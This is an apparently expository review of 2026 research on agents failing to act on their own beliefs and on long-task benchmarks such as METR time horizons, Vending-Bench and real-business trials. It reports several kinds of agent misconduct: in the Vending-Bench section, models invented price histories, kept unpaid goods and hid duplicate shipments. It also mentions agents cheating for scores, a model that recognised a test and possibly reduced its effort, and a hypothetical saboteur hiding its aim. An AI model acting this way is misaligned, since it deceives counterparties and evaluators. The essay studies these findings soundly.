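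*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that some gaps between knowing and doing arise because models are bad at acting randomly when the best policy requires it. That can't be the main problem here, since the rule nearly always picks out one button. Gemma seems to have had particular trouble with buttons it hadn't tried. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard rule. Further training with rewards also made smaller versions explore more. Gemma 2 was a small-to-medium model even at the time of the experiment, and much stronger ones have since replaced it.

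Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for a similar gap in GPT-OSS-20B, the model that kept picking up useless keys. They used its internal activity to estimate which square it believed it was on, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each square. From these estimates, they calculated how much of the loss from a bad move came from acting against its beliefs.

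Suppose the model's activity suggests an 80 per cent chance that it is on a square where stepping right is worth 1 and stepping left 0, and a 20 per cent chance that it is on one where the values are reversed. Stepping right has an expected value of 0.8 and stepping left 0.2. If the model steps left, it loses 0.6 by going against its own belief, a loss that Okcu and colleagues call the belief-action gap. It loses another 0.2 compared with an agent that knew exactly where it was.

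Over 3,194 moves, this gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The loss from uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.31, so reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. However, the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. Much of the measured gap may therefore come from poor estimates of what the model valued. In three examples that don't depend on these estimates, the model walked into a wall, although it answered correctly in a separate query that the way was blocked.

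The model also tended to settle on a move well before the decision appeared in its written reasoning. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 cases where a decision appeared in the text, the preference had settled first. The text still affected the move, because inserting the reasoning from a different decision changed the move to match.

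*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that, in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items about cancer cases, models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but left it out of their final decision. A model can mention a step without concluding that it should be taken. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap between reasoning and decision because it committed to an action more readily, though often to the wrong one.

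### Seeing the problem and ordering the wrong amount

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested larger models on a task where the right action is less obvious. Each model managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier appeared and cleared up. Every week the model read a dashboard of imperfect clues, wrote an assessment of the situation and placed an order.

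Deb and Krishnan compared its costs with those of two programs. One follows a fixed ordering rule and ignores the clues. The other calculates the probability of each hidden problem from the same clues and chooses what looks cheapest. The score is 0 for matching the first and 1 for matching the second. In one run the fixed rule cost $9,101, the calculating program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude scored

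(9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) ≈ 0.26

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week they began, yet two did worse on average than a fixed rule that detects no problems. The comparison with the calculating program is a little unfair to the models, because the program had the exact probabilities behind the simulation and they had only a description in words. But this can't explain why two of them did worse than the fixed rule.

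The models made different mistakes. DeepSeek ordered 80 units in response to a two-week canal closure, although 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week. GPT-5.4 often mentioned high freight prices, but in 87 per cent of the runs with a price spike it never fixed its rate. Claude correctly identified a blocked port, ran out of stock, and then ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind the blockage.

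Claude acted on its conclusion that it had enough on the way, but that conclusion was wrong because Claude had failed to combine two facts it had stated. Deb and Krishnan describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, but the fault was in working out the means, not in failing to act on means it had already identified. They finished their runs in July 2026, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

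### Irrational, or just wrong?

Qian and He (2026) define irrationality much more broadly in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*. They argue that a model can learn the right values in training and still fail to give the answers that best serve them. Their measure, rational value risk, is

risk = expected utility of an ideal reasoner's answers − expected utility of the model's answers

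In theory, the ideal reasoner uses the best possible setting of the model's weights, rather like Russell and Subramanian's best program for a given machine, but for mathematics and programming Qian and He assume that it gets everything right. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the risk is the error rate. On a set of competition problems, the error rate was 0.431 for GPT-5.5 and 0.885 for the older Qwen2.5-72B, whose error rate on school mathematics was only 0.042.

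This measure counts a lack of ability as irrationality, so a child who can't solve an olympiad problem would be irrational. Everitt and colleagues avoided this problem in the block-building tests by estimating each model's abilities. Qian and He also report that training a small model, Tülu 3, on human preferences and checkable answers cut its risk on school mathematics from 0.412 to 0.139. They take this to show that aligning a model's values reduces irrationality, but the training may just have made the model better at mathematics.

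Conversation has no correct answers, so a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stood in for the ideal reasoner. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of 0.079 when another DeepSeek model judged the answers and −0.002 when Qwen judged them itself. By its own standards, then, Qwen did as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qwen may have been biased towards its own answers, but instrumental rationality depends on an agent's own ends, which the outside judge may not share.

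Voting experiments provide the best evidence that language models make some errors for reasons other than inability. Qian and He had models answer the same question several times and then took the most common answer. On one set of mathematics problems, going from 2 votes to 32 cut the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 45 to 21 per cent. The model's weights didn't change, so it could often find the right answer but didn't do so reliably.

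### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Voting helps only if a model's mistakes vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much they do by dividing error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. The study calls variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence". Suppose the right order is 100 units, and several models each place it many times:

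| Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 80 or 120, equally often | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues applied similar calculations to multiple-choice exams, programming tasks and questions about safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all now superseded. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took longer reasoning. These questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had clearly higher error-incoherence.

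Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning alone probably does not cause the incoherence. A model may instead reason for longer when it is already failing to make progress.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance without changing bias, as expected in theory. Averaging four orders from the second model in the table would cut its variance from 400 to 100. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't repeat an action in the world, but it could still draft several orders before placing one.

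They concluded that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, it is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post from February 2026, objects that a ratio can't support this conclusion. The last model in the table is almost perfect and has the highest possible error-incoherence, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has none. The post adds that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most experiments. A member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

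Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, defended the general approach. He expects simple measurements of how errors change with scale to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. He also thinks people would be much better off with a model that had some variance and almost no bias. He is right about the model that orders 99 or 101, but low bias doesn't rule out a bad goal. For example, a saboteur who alternated between 80 and 120 to avoid suspicion would have no bias.

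*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. A model might give varying answers because it is guessing, loses track of a long calculation, or works out the right action but doesn't take it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare each answer with the reasoning that led to it, as Schmied and colleagues did with the buttons.

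## How well do current agents carry out long tasks?

In a long task, each step depends on earlier ones, and the agent has to decide for itself when it has finished. Suppose an agent has to find out why a company's website is slow and fix it. It first needs a way to find the cause, such as timing each part of the site. If the database seemed the most likely cause but turns out to be fast, the agent has to revise its plan. After making a change, it has to judge whether the change helped or the site just had fewer visitors. It also has to decide when the site is fast enough that it can stop working. Tests of long tasks differ in how much of this they involve, so the same agent can do very well on one and badly on another.

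### Measuring a task by the time people need

The best-known measure of long tasks is METR's time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.
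2. An agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the score by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which we can write as

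P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For illustration, let h be two hours and b be 1:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

An employer who needs success four times out of five could give this agent only half-hour tasks.

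The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up.

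The time horizon is therefore a good test of how well an agent finds means and revises plans. It is a weaker test of judgment, because nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have clear success criteria that a program can check.

### Small errors and how to repair them

Agents succeed less often at longer tasks partly because there are more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e, independently of the other steps, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing an n-step task is then (1 − e)^n.

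| Chance of a mistake per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 100 steps | Finishes 1,000 steps | Length at which it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never | 14 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would be hard to notice in tests of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

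Repairing mistakes has the same effect as making fewer. If an agent goes wrong in 1 per cent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of these mistakes, only 0.1 per cent of steps do lasting damage, and it too can manage 693 steps. But the checking has to be accurate. If the agent also wrongly "corrects" one in a hundred of its correct steps, about 1.1 per cent of steps do lasting damage, slightly more than if it hadn't checked at all. Checking also can't help with mistakes that can't be undone.

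*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributes its growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. This explanation fits the arithmetic well.

Independent slips can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had an even chance on every task of roughly that length, it would get the same result in all six attempts on only about 3 per cent of tasks. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. So the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent. When an agent fails a task every time, its errors are closer to bias than to variance, and it may lack some skill the task needs.

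### From two hours to a working week

In early 2025 the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figures come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

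Long time horizons were already hard to measure in the spring. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks, so the result depended on a few very long ones, and METR had measured human times for few of these. In the enlarged task set that METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured times, and the rest relied on estimates. In May the group warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are again estimates, so "about a week" is a rough figure.

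A steady doubling of AI time horizons may also hide periods of faster and slower progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

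METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

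Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It shows that models are quickly getting better at finding means to precisely specified ends, but not how fast they are improving when the ends are vaguer.

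METR's November update began to address that question by adding tasks that require judgment. In one, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent designing a test has to decide what would make the test worth running, and no program can check whether it has succeeded.

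### Planning when a key is called something else

Planning benchmarks test only the ability to find means to a given goal. Each problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. The solver has to produce a complete plan, and a program checks whether the plan works. Researchers can compare language models with classical planners, which search for a sequence of actions much as the General Problem Solver did but are far better at choosing where to search.

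A model might solve such a problem by remembering similar ones or by relying on what the words usually mean, so researchers disguise the names. *Mystery Blocksworld* has exactly the same structure as a puzzle about stacking blocks, but picking up a block is called "attack" and stacking it is called "overcome". The new names don't affect a classical planner, because it doesn't use the meanings of words.

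In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of ordinary block puzzles but only 52.8 per cent of those with disguised names. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a wider range of problems and compared them with LAMA, a strong classical planner. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary problems as LAMA. All three language models did worse when the names were disguised, though the loss was smaller than earlier studies had found. Developers have since replaced these models.

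The loss suggests that the models got some of their success from familiar words. Knowing what keys are for saves time in a world where keys open doors, but the association can mislead, as it may have done when GPT-OSS-20B went out of its way to collect a key in a grid with no door. An agent that has to plan in unfamiliar terms could sensibly translate the problem into a formal description and run a classical planner on it.

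These benchmarks leave out most of what makes long tasks hard for people. Every action works as described, so the agent never has to revise a plan halfway through. The goal is defined formally, so it is always clear when the agent has reached it.

### A year with a vending machine

Simulated businesses also test how agents handle unexpected problems. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones may go bankrupt. Deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. If the model can't pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, its run ends early. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

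By late September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs, which built the test, reports that the best models keep using their tools at the same rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. The first requires pursuing an end for thousands of steps, and the second requires finding means to it. A model also has to change its plans whenever a supplier disappears. It can judge its results fairly easily from its bank balance, and it doesn't have to decide when to stop.

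In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the models used some dishonest means: Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Under their instructions, only the final balance would count. As with the forbidden shortcuts, a model's score depends partly on which means it will use.

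A model's beliefs about the test also affect how well it does. Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of general ability when it came out in November, but ranked twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, the model knew that it was in a test and remembered details of a paper about it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

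Fable's suspicions were largely correct, since the designers had planned for suppliers to fail. But a simulated bankruptcy still lowers the simulated balance, so if the model's goal was a high balance, knowing about the test gave it no reason to run the business less well. It may have put less effort into a balance it knew was fictional, or it may just be a cautious buyer. We can't tell which from the score alone, so this is again the problem of telling effort from ability.

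### Fifteen businesses with real money

Andon Labs then moved from simulation to real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses at the end of November, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business. The models had to come up with the businesses themselves and run them without human help. They could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers.

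All fifteen lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* work out as follows:

| Model | Sales in all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing at all would have beaten all three.

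Spending little was a good choice if a model's end was to have as much money as possible after 77 hours and it expected advertising to lose money. If its end was to build a profitable business, it had barely begun. Few human founders would make a profit in their first three days either, so the result doesn't show that the businesses were hopeless. A longer run would be more informative, especially about whether the models drop ideas that nobody wants to buy. Vending-Bench hardly tests that kind of judgment, because its designers built in demand for snacks.

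### Agents at work in an AI company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the largest published study of agents doing real research, examined research tasks that the company's staff had given to agents. In October 2026, agents finished without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The signs of trouble in a training run are mostly known, but inference code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system, so there are more ways to write code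 that seems to work and doesn't.

The 46 per cent figure seems hard to reconcile with a horizon of a week. On the earlier illustrative curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at a three-hour task 93 per cent of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the horizon badly overstates what agents can do in practice. Extrapolating METR's measurements to the best models of September, he gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out at about 12 minutes.

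Part of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure time. METR's professionals are new to the code they work on, while OpenAI's researchers already know theirs. A job that takes one of those researchers three hours might take a newcomer a day or more, so it would count as a much longer task on METR's scale.

METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on a scoring program. The program checks only what its author thought to check, while a colleague also notices that the code is unreadable or solves the wrong problem.

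Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at high success rates. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers hand over can't be done as described, even a perfect agent would finish only 75 per cent of them, so it would have no 80 per cent horizon. A good agent would report that such a task is impossible, but this would count as a failure on this measure.

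Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can take over in an office. His ratio of 133 is much less reliable, because it compares an extrapolation with data that OpenAI collected in a different way. Both sets of measurements show rapid improvement. OpenAI's success rate on these tasks doubled in seven months.

In an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This division of labour matches the test results fairly well, since agents get the tasks where someone else has already defined success.

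### Recognising good work

Freelance work shows why judging results is hard to delegate. The Remote Labor Index is a collection of freelance projects, many involving design software. The Decoder reported that by July 2026 agents could complete 16 per cent of the projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5 per cent eight months before. In the latest version of the test, a second agent reviews the work as critically as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it.

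This is the same kind of error correction as in the earlier calculation, and it has the same weakness. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a picture by GPT-5.5 that was supposed to show a three-dimensional model. A reviewer could discover that it was a fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the shapes. An AI reviewer that can't use the software reliably won't do this, so it misses the mistakes that the first agent is likely to make. The index relies on people for scoring for the same reason.

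Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI tested this sort of judgment. The group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

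In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, which is a weakness in finding means to an end. They had trouble identifying the key findings in their own results. They also relied on their first attempts, so they seldom revised a plan.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may explain some of their reliance on first attempts, because an agent that already thinks its draft is better than an expert's has no reason to write another. Giving it more time would then do little good, because it would stop at the same point, believing it had reached its goal.
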